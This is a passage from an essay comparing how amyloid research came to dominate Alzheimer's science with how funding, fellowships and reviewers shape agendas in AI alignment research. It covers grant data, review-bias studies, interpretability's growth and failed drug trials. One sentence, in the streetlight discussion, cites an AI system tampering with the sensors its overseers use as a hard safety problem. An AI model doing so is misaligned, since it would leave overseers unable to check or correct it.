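The point about shareholders is plausible and fits the definition of lock-in well, since it makes past spending a reason to keep spending. The point about regulators doesn't fit the dates. The US Food and Drug Administration didn't approve an amyloid drug for clearing plaques until 2021, and the latest of the large trials that Guth describes began in 2020. Companies may have hoped for such a decision when they started those trials, but they can't have been drawn in by the precedent.

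Another, more innocent explanation is that a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single trial will want a target with strong evidence in people, which amyloid had from the family mutations. *Beyond the streetlight* (Cary, Wiley and colleagues, 2026) compared drug targets using a score that combines genetic evidence with measurements from patients' brains, and the gene for the amyloid precursor protein ranked second out of nearly 25,000. Companies that each choose the best-looking target will tend to choose the same one, like Kitcher's high-minded chemists.

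But the evidence doesn't explain why other targets got so much less attention than amyloid. Cary and colleagues found 80 trials of 36 drugs aimed at the amyloid precursor protein or its products, and 19 trials of 17 drugs aimed at tau. APOE, the gene with the best-known risk variant, ranked third on their list of genes, just behind amyloid's gene, but they found only two trials of one drug aimed at it.

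They point out that part of the reason is timing, because drug programmes take many years and much of the genetic data is recent. Another part looks like the increasing returns in Arthur's model. Researchers go where chemical tools and background knowledge already exist, and each new project adds to them. Of the targets that companies had tested in Alzheimer's trials, 83% already had an approved drug for some disease, compared with only about 10% of the top-scoring targets.

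Counting drugs instead of trials makes the field look broader. *The Alzheimer's disease drug development landscape* (2021) found that amyloid was the target of 11% of drugs in human trials and 19% of those at an earlier stage. UNLV's *Alzheimer's drug development pipeline shows impressive growth and diversity* puts the share in human trials at 18% in 2026, the same as in 2024. The 2021 and 2026 figures come from different teams with different lists, so they are weak evidence that amyloid's share has risen since 2021, though they do suggest it has stopped falling. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) reports that 35% more drugs are in trials than a decade ago, so many other ideas can be tested even with amyloid's share steady at about a fifth.

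### What happened when the budget grew

The NIH's spending on Alzheimer's and other dementias rose from $631 million in 2015 to $2.4 billion in 2019, and will be more than $3.9 billion in 2026, according to *Realizing the National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), published by the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, the lobbying arm of the Alzheimer's Association.

Congress drove the increase. In its 2015 budget it declined to set aside a fixed sum for Alzheimer's, warning that this could politicise how the NIH chooses projects. A year later it set aside $936 million, and the sum rose every year after that. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NIH was getting more than it could spend well, and wanted to open the money to research on ageing in general. The NIH had to spend the money on Alzheimer's but could choose which theories of the disease to fund.

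The growth helps show why other theories had done badly before. Dennis Selkoe, a leading defender of the amyloid hypothesis, has blamed the small budgets of the 1980s to the 2000s, though he accepts that broader research would have left the field further ahead. His explanation makes sense, because a review panel with little money may spend all of it on the favourite theory. With six times the money, the same panel would also fund proposals it ranked lower.

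That seems to be roughly what happened. By June 2024 the NIH's National Institute on Aging had 461 active dementia trials, of which 201 were about care and caregiving, 152 tested non-drug treatments, and only 67 tested drugs. The early-stage drugs it has supported include ones aimed at inflammation, metabolism and blood vessels as well as amyloid and tau. This range of work also helps explain the Association's low percentage, if its total includes projects with no drug target.

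But an agenda's share of a field can shrink without anyone leaving it. If amyloid treatments had received 14% of the 2026 budget, they would have received about $550 million, nearly as much as the NIH spent on all dementia work in 2015. This is a rough estimate, because the 14% is an upper limit and is a share of projects rather than money. Still, it shows that a field can diversify by adding new work while the old agenda keeps its laboratories and staff. Lock-in is much easier to see when budgets are flat and a new idea can get money only if an old one loses it.

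### Who pays for alignment research

Alignment has no counterpart to the NIH's spending records. In 2026, one researcher compiled a useful substitute from funders' announcements, tax filings and other public documents. The dataset covers AI safety in a broad sense, including policy work. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, of which 79 are grants worth about $764 million in total.

For years most of the money for AI alignment came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed mainly by the foundation Good Ventures. It increased its spending on technical AI safety from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017 and $82 million in 2021. A single grant to OpenAI made up $30 million of the 2017 total. In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving and began to pool money from several donors.

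A field with so few funders is fragile. In 2022 a second large donor, the FTX Future Fund, said it would give about $160 million. Its AI safety grants in the dataset total $18.7 million. That November the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, and the fund shut down as a result.

Governments then became major funders. Since 2023 the dataset has recorded $159 million for the UK's AI Safety Institute and its research programmes, $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, and $36.5 million for a Canadian institute. Government sources together make up about 44% of the listed grants. Open Philanthropy makes up 23%, or about a third if its larger annual totals replace the individual grants. These figures somewhat overstate the governments' share, because several of their entries are budgets announced for the next four or five years, and some of that money may never be spent.

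Investors have put another $268 million into safety start-ups. Most of it went to companies that sell protection against attacks on AI systems, but Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million.

Most philanthropic funding for 2026 is still unknown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second-largest private donor in the dataset, planned to give $20–40 million in the autumn, after about $35 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving has not published a total for AI in 2025, although it announced a $40 million call for proposals in technical safety that year.

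A field can have one main funder without having one main idea. Open Philanthropy dominated AI safety funding but spread its grants over many research directions. In Alzheimer's, several rival companies, each with its own money, aimed their largest trials at the same target. Adding funders may therefore add little variety if they all take advice from the same people or look for the same kind of evidence. A single funder can also change direction quickly, for better or worse, because it doesn't have to wait for others to move first.

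### Is interpretability taking over?

Interpretability appears poorly funded if only grants are counted. The dataset lists $1.04 million in grants for interpretability and $96.7 million for evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. Taken at face value, these figures mean evaluations received 93 times as much.

Neither figure measures the work well. The evaluations figure includes the entire budgets of three public bodies, in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which total about $66 million. The interpretability figure includes only grants that the dataset's compiler could tie to that direction. Another $326 million went to general support such as fellowships and new funds, and $84 million isn't assigned to any direction. Some of this must have paid for interpretability, if only through students who chose to work on it. Goodfire's investors alone put in almost 50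 times as much as the listed interpretability grants.

The dataset's largest omission is the AI companies' own research. Anthropic has produced much of the best-known work on interpretability, but none of its salaries or computing costs appear as grants. Even a team of twenty researchers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about ten times what the dataset lists for interpretability over two decades. The true cost of the companies' teams could be many times higher, so the grant figures can't show whether interpretability has too much money or too little.

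Drug companies are private too, but they have to register their trials, so outsiders can see where they made their largest investments. Guth based his whole analysis on the public register. AI companies don't have to register their research, and what they announce is hard to convert into dollar amounts. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a new team working on how to supervise very capable AI, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. The episode suggests that company money may be easier to withdraw from an alignment agenda than from a large drug trial, which would make lock-in less likely but leave promising work exposed to sudden cuts.

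Paper counts are a rough substitute for the missing budgets. The dataset contains yearly counts of papers posted on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before publication. One count covers papers that match interpretability terms, such as "sparse autoencoder". Another covers papers that match general AI safety phrases, with each paper counted once.

| Year | Interpretability papers | AI safety papers | First as a percentage of second |
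|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

These percentages aren't strictly shares, because the first column can include papers that the second doesn't, such as a paper on sparse autoencoders that never mentions safety. Like Piller's count of projects that mention amyloid, the searches match words, so some of the growth may come from researchers adopting a fashionable label for work they were already doing.

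With that caution, interpretability papers increased almost tenfold in four years, which would feel like a takeover to anyone in the field, but safety papers as a whole grew slightly faster. The figures therefore don't clearly show interpretability taking over. The result also depends on the starting year, since interpretability's share of safety papers fell slightly from 2021 but grew by nearly half in the single year from 2024. One year is too little to establish a trend, but it is a reason to check the 2026 count when it is complete.

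Interpretability is not the most written-about method either. A search for work on training models from human preferences found 1,777 papers in 2025, almost three times as many as for interpretability. Most of those probably have little to do with safety, since the method is now a standard way to make commercial chatbots more useful. A better measure of concentration would be the number of staff and the amount of computing power each AI company assigns to each alignment agenda each year. The companies could publish those numbers without revealing any research results.

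## Reviewers, hiring and careers as gates

An agenda's share of a field depends on thousands of small decisions about which proposals to fund, whom to hire and what to publish. Gatekeeping means that a few people control those decisions. In 2019 the science journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists whose ideas about Alzheimer's lay outside the amyloid hypothesis. They told her that believers in amyloid had for decades influenced who got grants, tenure, space in top journals and speaking slots at conferences, and several used the word "cabal". Begley disagreed with the word because, in her account, the amyloid researchers were not organised, had no bad intentions and believed that concentrating on amyloid was the surest way to a drug.

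### Three scientists outside the amyloid hypothesis

In 1991 Ruth Itzhaki, a molecular neurobiologist at the University of Manchester, found herpes simplex virus in the brains of elderly people who had died with Alzheimer's. She came to suspect that infection helps cause the disease and that plaques are one of its effects. In 2004 she applied to the Alzheimer's Association for a Zenith Fellowship, an award meant for research that may challenge orthodoxy. One of the four reviewers gave her proposal 10s, the top score. Another gave it 3 on key criteria because nobody had conclusive evidence that the virus played a major role, and a third called the subject "a fringe topic". Itzhaki didn't get the fellowship. New ideas can't meet a requirement for conclusive evidence before the research that could supply it is funded.

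Rachael Neve helped establish the amyloid hypothesis. In 1987 her laboratory was one of the first four to clone the gene for the amyloid precursor protein. Two years later she and Bruce Yankner reported that a fragment of that protein longer than amyloid-beta killed neurons in a dish, while amyloid-beta did not. Neve told Begley that an NIH programme officer, an official who manages a group of grants, had warned her to work with amyloid researchers or get no more money from his institute.

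Neve gives a more favorable account of the officer in *Rachael Neve* (2022), a later essay about her career. She recalls that he recommended a "pro-amyloid collaborator" but also renewed her grant when its score was too low to qualify. He may have been warning her about the reviewers rather than threatening her.

NIH panels rejected many proposals from George Perry, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas at San Antonio and a longtime critic of the hypothesis. A friend on one panel told him that a grant had been rejected because of his views on amyloid. Perry says the reviewer responsible came up to him at a meeting a few weeks later and asked why he wrote articles questioning amyloid. This is the most direct accusation of the three, but it depends on a friend's account of a private discussion.

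Perry still became a dean, but some other researchers changed subjects. When Malú Tansey gave her first university talk as a junior faculty member in 2002, on inflammation in the brain, a senior colleague stood up and said inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She has since worked mainly on Parkinson's disease. A young researcher in Nikolaos Robakis's laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York saw an NIH panel refuse even to discuss Robakis's proposals, and left for a safer topic. Figures for rejected proposals don't include researchers who leave before applying for a grant.

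### How one low score can sink a proposal

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) describes how the NIH chooses projects. The NIH sends each proposal to a panel of working scientists, and up to three of them read it closely and give it a first score. The panel drops the weakest third to half without discussion, as happened to Robakis. All the members then vote on the rest, and the panel averages their votes. An NIH institute funds the proposals in order of score until its money runs out. Officials depart from that order in fewer than 4% of cases, and Neve's renewal was apparently one of them.

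Averaging reviewers' scores puts proposals that divide reviewers at a disadvantage, especially when money is scarce. Suppose four reviewers score two proposals out of 10. The first gets 10, 10, 10 and 3, an average of 8.25. The second gets 9, 9, 8 and 8, an average of 8.5. If there is enough money for all proposals above 8, both are funded. If the cutoff is 8.4 instead, only the second is funded, even though three of the four reviewers gave the first a perfect score. Neve remembers the NIH funding the top 35–40% of proposals in the early 1980s. By the time of Li's draft, it was rejecting more than 80% of applicants.

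When funding is this scarce, a minority of reviewers can keep an idea out without planning to. Suppose three in ten reviewers would give a very low score to any proposal that ignored amyloid, and that one such score is enough for rejection. A proposal that goes to four randomly chosen reviewers has a 0.7⁴, or about 24%, chance of avoiding that group. So 30% of reviewers would block about 76% of these proposals, even if the other 70% of reviewers were open to new ideas.

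Neve saw something similar as a reviewer for the Alzheimer's Association. Two people read each proposal and had to agree on a score. She might give a proposal on another theory a 9 while the second reviewer, a believer in amyloid, gave it a 1. Any likely compromise would be too low to win a competition. Neve also says that some of these reviewers were angry with the applicants, though she was not neutral herself.

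Rejections can also lead to more rejections. Nearly half a dozen journals turned down Itzhaki's 1991 finding before a specialist virology journal accepted it. In 2010 a reviewer of one of her funding proposals complained that few of her papers had appeared in the most highly regarded journals. NIH reviewers must consider an applicant's qualifications, and they expect so many preliminary results that, according to Li, researchers often apply for money to do work they have nearly finished. Scientists without a grant will struggle to produce those results. Neve kept her laboratory open in the late 1990s only because private donors with no stake in amyloid gave her money.

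### The reply from amyloid researchers

Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California, a leading supporter of the hypothesis, told Begley that reviewers have a responsibility to choose the most promising studies and that he thought they had done so. He disagreed that more openness would have brought the field further. Dennis Selkoe also denied any deliberate attempt to block other approaches, but he admitted that broader research would have left the field further ahead. His admission is stronger evidence than most of the complaints because his own side had won.

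Begley sought out people whose ideas were out of favour. Most NIH applications fail whatever their subject, so many amyloid researchers must have had good proposals rejected too. Applicants also can't easily tell whether a panel disliked the theory or the experiment, so we can't tell from these stories how often bias decided the outcome. The written reviews Itzhaki received are better evidence because the reviewers gave their reasons. Zaven Khachaturian's testimony is too, because he oversaw the NIH's early spending on Alzheimer's and had no rejected grant of his own to explain. He said that amyloid partisans had spread through drug companies, journals and review panels until people stopped asking questions.

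The stories also cannot show that the rejected ideas would have worked. Daniel Alkon left the NIH in 1999 and later helped found a company to develop bryostatin, a drug meant to restore connections between neurons. He told Begley that the field would be 10 or 15 years further ahead if amyloid had not dominated it. Drug companies had turned him away because they wanted treatments that removed amyloid, but bryostatin's results in an early trial were only mediocre.

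### Are reviewers biased towards their own subject?

Measuring bias requires comparing proposals of similar quality. Li linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the panels that judged them, and measured the quality of each application, funded or not, by the publications and citations the applicant soon earned on the same subject. An applicant counted as working in a reviewer's area if the reviewer had cited their work in the previous five years.

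Reviewers tend to cite good scientists more, so a simple comparison could not have separated an applicant's quality from their closeness to the panel. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones.

In Li's 2013 draft, each additional permanent panel member from an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%. But reviewers were also better at judging the quality of work in their own area. Li estimated that if panels had treated applicants from their members' areas like any others, the quality of NIH-funded research would have fallen by 2–3%. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li says more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate"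 the costs of bias.

This partly justifies panels full of amyloid researchers, who would favour amyloid proposals but would also be good at choosing among them. But Li measures quality largely by citations. In a field where most people work on amyloid, a good amyloid paper has more people who might cite it than an equally good paper on herpes, so a panel that favoured amyloid could look well informed by that measure.

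Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found the opposite bias. In part of a real grant competition at an American medical school, they had 142 researchers score 150 short proposals, about 15 each, assigned at random and without the applicants' names. The researchers scored the proposals closest to their own work roughly one point lower, on a 10-point scale, than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults. Li may have found favouritism instead because NIH reviewers know whose proposal they are reading and may want their own area to get the money. That is a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways.

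The same experiment also examined how novelty affected a proposal's score, which is more relevant to a scientist with an unusual theory. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty helped, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored badly. In their main estimate, the most novel proposal scores 2.7 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal.

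That number comes from 689 of the 2,130 scores and depends on adjustments for the topic, the author's record and features of the text. Without adjustments, the gap is only 0.25 points and could easily be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. Still, they found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests, so reviewers with nothing to gain may also mark down very novel ideas.

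### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They took 3,076 small research areas in which these scientists had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientists had not died.

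After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decrease. Outsiders' output grew most among papers that ended up in the most-cited 1%, where it rose about 38%, while their least-cited work did not increase. Most of the new authors had done little or nothing in the area before, and they took up its main questions using newer ideas from elsewhere.

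There is little evidence that the stars kept outsiders out by rejecting their papers and grants. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had mostly chosen not to challenge a famous scientist in the first place. The stars' former collaborators may have kept some outsiders out, since fewer arrived when more of the collaborators sat on review panels or when the area was close-knit, but many of these differences were too uncertain to rely on.

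If deterrence matters this much, a study of panel decisions will understate the effect of bias, as Li points out in an interview with Love in *When the Experts Are Biased*. A researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field may put less into her research and her application long before any panel meets. Deterrence explains Tansey's story better than blocked grants do.

However, the outsiders did not publish more in total. They shifted work from other subjects to the star's area, and their papers seldom overturned what people there already believed. The areas were small, averaging about 76 papers each. Amyloid research is much larger and has had many leaders at once, so it's hard to say how many people their presence has deterred.

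### How citations can turn a guess into a fact

Reviewers also rely on what the literature seems to have established. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one claim about amyloid through 242 papers. The claim is that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce amyloid-beta and are damaged by it.

Ten of the papers contained original data on whether amyloid or its precursors were abnormally present in the fibres. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the critical papers, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. Later authors largely ignored the critical findings. Of 214 citations to the ten papers,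 94% went to the four supportive ones, an average of about 50 for each supportive paper and two for each critical one.

Some authors also cited guesses as if they were facts. One early paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it to support the unqualified statement that the deposits come first. Greenberg then asked the NIH for 27 funded grant proposals related to the claim and received nine. Eight of them contained distortions of this kind, which applicants sometimes used to justify their funding requests.

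Greenberg suggests that researchers repeated the claim because it helped them apply for funding. Applicants need a strong hypothesis based on the published literature, and an accepted claim is an easy way to have one. Many authors may never have seen the critical papers, because no review article mentioned them. Greenberg did no experiments to test the claim, and a single claim about muscle can't show that the literature on Alzheimer's has the same fault. Selective citation may be common in medicine, however. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 studies of an operation to remove tumours from the lung. The studies cited one another heavily and hardly ever cited an article questioning whether the operation worked.

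### How newcomers enter alignment research

A newcomer to alignment needs approval from a series of people, since the field has no single body like the NIH that judges most proposals. The most detailed account of this process is Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a magazine article based largely on interviews. The article criticizes the field's funders, even though its publisher gets most of its money from one of the main ones, Coefficient Giving.

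Many people enter alignment research through a fellowship such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. According to Transformer, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard. Mentors' interests probably shape what the fellows learn. If interpretability researchers offer 40 of 100 places, about 40 fellows will work on interpretability, even if most applicants would have preferred something else. Some of those fellows will later become mentors. This is only an inference from how such programmes work, and admission rates don't show which agendas fellows choose or are later hired to work on. Yearly counts of both would be a much better test.

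The next step is getting a job, and knowing people helps. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knows is much easier than checking a stranger. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners at other safety organisations and AI companies. Many funders and organisations also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Altair's preference is reasonable for a small team in a hurry, but if every team does the same, people from outside these circles will have trouble entering the field and bringing their ideas into it.

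Limited access to computing power and models is another obstacle. The most advanced models are closed to outsiders, and a university can't afford to train its own. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers think they have to join a company to work on the best systems. Some company employees report having little more access than academics, but the belief may still influence people's choices, much as outsiders in Azoulay and colleagues' study stayed away from areas that nobody had closed to them.

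Publishing in alignment is easier than in medicine in one way, because anyone can post a paper online without waiting for a journal, so no reviewer can keep a finding out of sight. It is also harder, because researchers get much of their reputation on LessWrong, a discussion site, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a newcomer has to win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

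Company researchers also face internal review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before release and commented mostly on how the work would look. He said people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. Someone with confidential company data can't take it to a different publisher, whereas an Alzheimer's researcher who lost a grant could at least try another funder.

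Critics think these pressures have favoured interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on language models, gave a more relaxed explanation in a 2024 paper, writing that students need advisers, funders need people to fund and "There is free pizza". Researchers in older branches of language research also complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore their work and rediscover methods they already had.

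Alignment research has some features of gatekeeping, but the evidence is weaker than for Alzheimer's research. Nobody quoted in the article describes losing a grant for doubting interpretability, as Perry says he did for doubting amyloid. In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, which shows that at least one large employer could scale back the agenda without waiting for anyone to retire or die.

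### Looking under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the researcher John Wentworth accuses most of his colleagues of working on easy problems and neglecting the ones that could decide whether humanity survives advanced AI. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight, because the light is there, although he lost them in the park.

Wentworth's main explanation doesn't require gatekeepers. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He soon has some small results, so he continues and his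 funders keep paying. Everyone can see that Bob has produced something, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes the world safer.

To see how strong this kind of selection could be, suppose a field begins with equal numbers of people on a quick agenda and a slow one. Each year, 60% of those on the quick agenda and 30% of those on the slow one have enough results to stay. Newcomers replace those who leave, joining each agenda in proportion to the people who remain on it.

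| Year | Share on the quick agenda | Share on the slow agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% |

The slow agenda nearly disappears in three years even if it is just as valuable. If newcomers always split evenly between the two agendas, the quick one would instead settle at about 64%. The people who choose which fellowships to offer could therefore influence the final balance more than those who choose which established researchers to keep.

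Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third imaginary researcher, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She sees no way to start on this deep problem, so she flinches, goes back to something easier, and only afterwards finds a reason why the easier work is useful. Wentworth thinks company leaders have a similar bias towards theories of safety that allow them to keep building. He also blames recruitment through student clubs, whose members, in his view, mostly lack the technical training to see how to start on the hard problems.

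Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and links to other essays for the argument. He also concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones under his selection model. His account of Carol is hard to test, because he expects people like her to deny it and to find a new excuse whenever someone refutes the old one. A researcher with a good reason for choosing an easier project would therefore look just like one who had flinched from a harder one.

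The usual reply to the streetlight argument is that tractability is a good reason to choose a problem. Suppose a hard problem is ten times as important as an easier one, but a year's work has a 0.1% chance of solving the hard problem and a 5% chance of solving the easier one. Working on the easier problem then has five times the expected benefit. Quick feedback also lets researchers discover mistakes before they have built years of work on them. Even some people who make the streetlight argument accept that interpretability is popular because its projects are well defined and give results soon. Others suspect that it also attracts researchers because it teaches engineering skills that lead to well-paid jobs at AI companies.

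Wentworth could accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumption that solving the easier problem is worth a tenth as much as solving the hard one. If the solution contributes nothing to controlling very advanced AI, its value is zero, however tractable the problem is. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether results on today's models will carry over to future ones.

The sociologist Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer research in the 1980s, called a problem "doable" when the experiment works, the laboratory has the people and equipment for it, and funders and colleagues outside the laboratory want the result. Itzhaki's herpes research met the first two conditions but had trouble with the third. Eliciting latent knowledge fails the first, since Alice couldn't find anything to try. Many interpretability projects seem to meet all three. A student can examine a small model on modest equipment,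 a mentor knows the methods, and a funder can see the features. On this view, choosing such a project is ordinary scientific behaviour and only weak evidence that the project matters.

Amyloid research became easier in the mid-1990s, when the biotechnology company Athena Neurosciences engineered mice with a mutated human amyloid gene. The mice developed plaques and lost their memories, and removing the amyloid partly restored them. Scientists everywhere could now get clear experimental answers without waiting decades for a person to fall ill, but only about mice. By 2019 Alkon was saying that hundreds of trials had targeted amyloid and "none of it worked in patients".

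## Failed drug trials and how the amyloid hypothesis survived them

To test whether drugs that cleared amyloid from mice would help people, companies gave thousands of patients either a drug or a placebo, usually for about 18 months. Researchers judged each trial by its primary endpoint, an outcome they chose before the trial started. Karran and Hardy reviewed six amyloid drugs that finished phase 3 in the five years to 2014, and none had met its primary endpoint.

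The table lists the main trials in order. Most of the later drugs are antibodies, proteins that attach to amyloid and can help the immune system remove it. The fourth column shows target engagement, evidence that a drug did what it was designed to do in the body, whether or not patients benefited. Doctors measure plaque with brain scans and report it in centiloids, a scale on which a healthy young brain scores about 0 and a typical Alzheimer's patient about 100. Most of the plaque figures come from *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026), which collected them from trial reports.

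| Drug and year of result | How it works | Patients | Effect on amyloid | Primary endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semagacestat, 2010 | Blocks gamma-secretase | 2,600 with mild to moderate dementia | Lowered amyloid-beta in the blood | Missed; patients got worse |
| Bapineuzumab, 2012 | Antibody | 4,500 with mild to moderate dementia | Removed no plaque | Missed |
| Solanezumab, 2012 | Antibody | 2,000 with mild to moderate dementia | Removed no plaque | Missed |
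| Solanezumab, 2016 | Antibody | 2,129 with mild dementia | Removed no plaque | Missed |
| Verubecestat, 2017 and 2018 | Blocks BACE, the enzyme that makes the first cut | 1,958 with mild to moderate dementia; 1,454 at an earlier stage | Lowered amyloid-beta in spinal fluid by over 60% | Missed in both trials |
| Aducanumab, 2019 | Antibody | 3,285 with early disease | Removed 64 and 54 centiloids | Met in one trial, missed in the other |
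| Lecanemab, 2022 | Antibody | 1,795 with early disease | Removed 59 centiloids | Met |
| Gantenerumab, 2022 | Antibody | 1,965 with early disease | Removed 66 and 56 centiloids | Missed in both trials |
| Donanemab, 2023 | Antibody | 1,736 with early disease | Removed 88 centiloids | Met |

### Drugs that were poor tests of the hypothesis

Some of the early failures are weak evidence against the amyloid hypothesis because the drugs were bad. The makers of tarenflurbil wanted it to change where the enzyme gamma-secretase cuts, so that it produced shorter, less sticky amyloid fragments. In laboratory cells this took a concentration of about 250 micromolar, but the drug reached only about 1 micromolar in the brains of mice. The makers still tested it in a trial with 1,684 patients.

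Tramiprosate was supposed to stop amyloid from clumping, which should have left more of it loose in the spinal fluid. But in a phase 2 trial with 58 patients, the amyloid level in the fluid fell by up to 70%. Karran and Hardy point out that doctors normally read a fall like this as a sign that more amyloid is settling in the brain. The developers found the result interesting enough to start a trial with 1,052 patients. After that trial failed, the drug was sold without a prescription as a memory supplement.

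Semagacestat did more harm. When Eli Lilly tried it on 51 patients for 18 weeks, amyloid-beta fell in their blood, but in phase 3 the patients who took it lost more of their mental abilities than those on placebo and had more skin cancer. The drug blocks gamma-secretase, an enzyme that also cuts other proteins, including Notch, which cells need to develop normally. Defenders of the hypothesis attributed the harm to this side effect. They did not invent the explanation to excuse the result, because chemists had already been looking for drugs that spared Notch.

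These three failures were therefore weak reasons to give up on amyloid, but a better reason to criticise the companies for putting over 5,300 people into trials that were unlikely to give a conclusive result.

Verubecestat was a fairer test because it clearly lowered amyloid-beta in the fluid around the brain. Merck stopped the first trial in 2017 when it saw no prospect of a benefit. It stopped the second in 2018, after patients on the higher dose declined slightly faster than those on placebo. BACE cuts other proteins too, and Guth notes that researchers had published warnings about its role in healthy neurons before companies launched the third and fourth large trials of BACE drugs. In one of those later trials, patients on elenbecestat had more side effects than patients on placebo, as the critics had predicted.

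### Did the treatment come too late?

The usual defence of the amyloid hypothesis after a failed trial was that treatment came too late, and Eli Lilly made that claim testable with solanezumab. When the company pooled the patients with mild disease from its two failed trials of the drug, those given it had declined more slowly on cognitive tests.

A benefit that appears only in a subgroup is often luck. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one subgroup, it has a 26% chance of looking effective in at least one of six independent subgroups. Bapineuzumab had already seemed to help two subgroups in phase 2, people who finished the course and people without the APOE4 risk variant, but it failed in phase 3. Eli Lilly properly tested its subgroup result by running a new trial of solanezumab only in people with mild dementia. The trial missed its primary endpoint in 2016.

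Researchers then tried treating people even earlier. In the A4 trial, they gave solanezumab for more than four years to people who had amyloid on their scans but no symptoms, and the drug did not slow their decline. Verubecestat's second trial had also enrolled patients at an earlier stage of the disease than its first. After each failure, supporters of the hypothesis had argued for treating people earlier.

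But these trials were poor tests of the whole claim, since solanezumab never removed plaque. In A4, amyloid kept rising in both groups, though by 7.7 centiloids less in people on the drug. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably say that nobody had yet cleared the plaques early. However, this defence requires a fair test both to clear the plaques and to do so early, and each added condition makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

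Guth complains that the failures hardly changed what researchers wrote. He cites a study of 445 articles that referred to Hardy and Higgins's 1992 article between 1992 and 2019. Of these, 62% were neutral about it, 35% were positive and only a few were sceptical. A neutral citation often just records where an idea came from, so the study is weak evidence of stubbornness, but one might have expected more open doubt after 2012.

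### The wrong form of amyloid

Another explanation was that the drugs had attacked the wrong form of amyloid. Solanezumab binds single molecules, and some researchers thought the toxic form was the small, soluble clumps that come between single molecules and plaques. Lecanemab, which was designed to target large soluble clumps, worked, but it also cleared plaque, so its success doesn't show which effect mattered. Donanemab binds only to plaque and did at least as well.

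A more direct test came in October 2026 with sabirnetug, an antibody Acumen Pharmaceuticals designed to target small soluble clumps. *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial* (Walters, 2026) reports that the drug lowered amyloid but missed its primary endpoint, and that Acumen is stopping development. One phase 2 trial can't rule the idea out, but this one was its best chance of clear support.

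### The antibodies that cleared plaque

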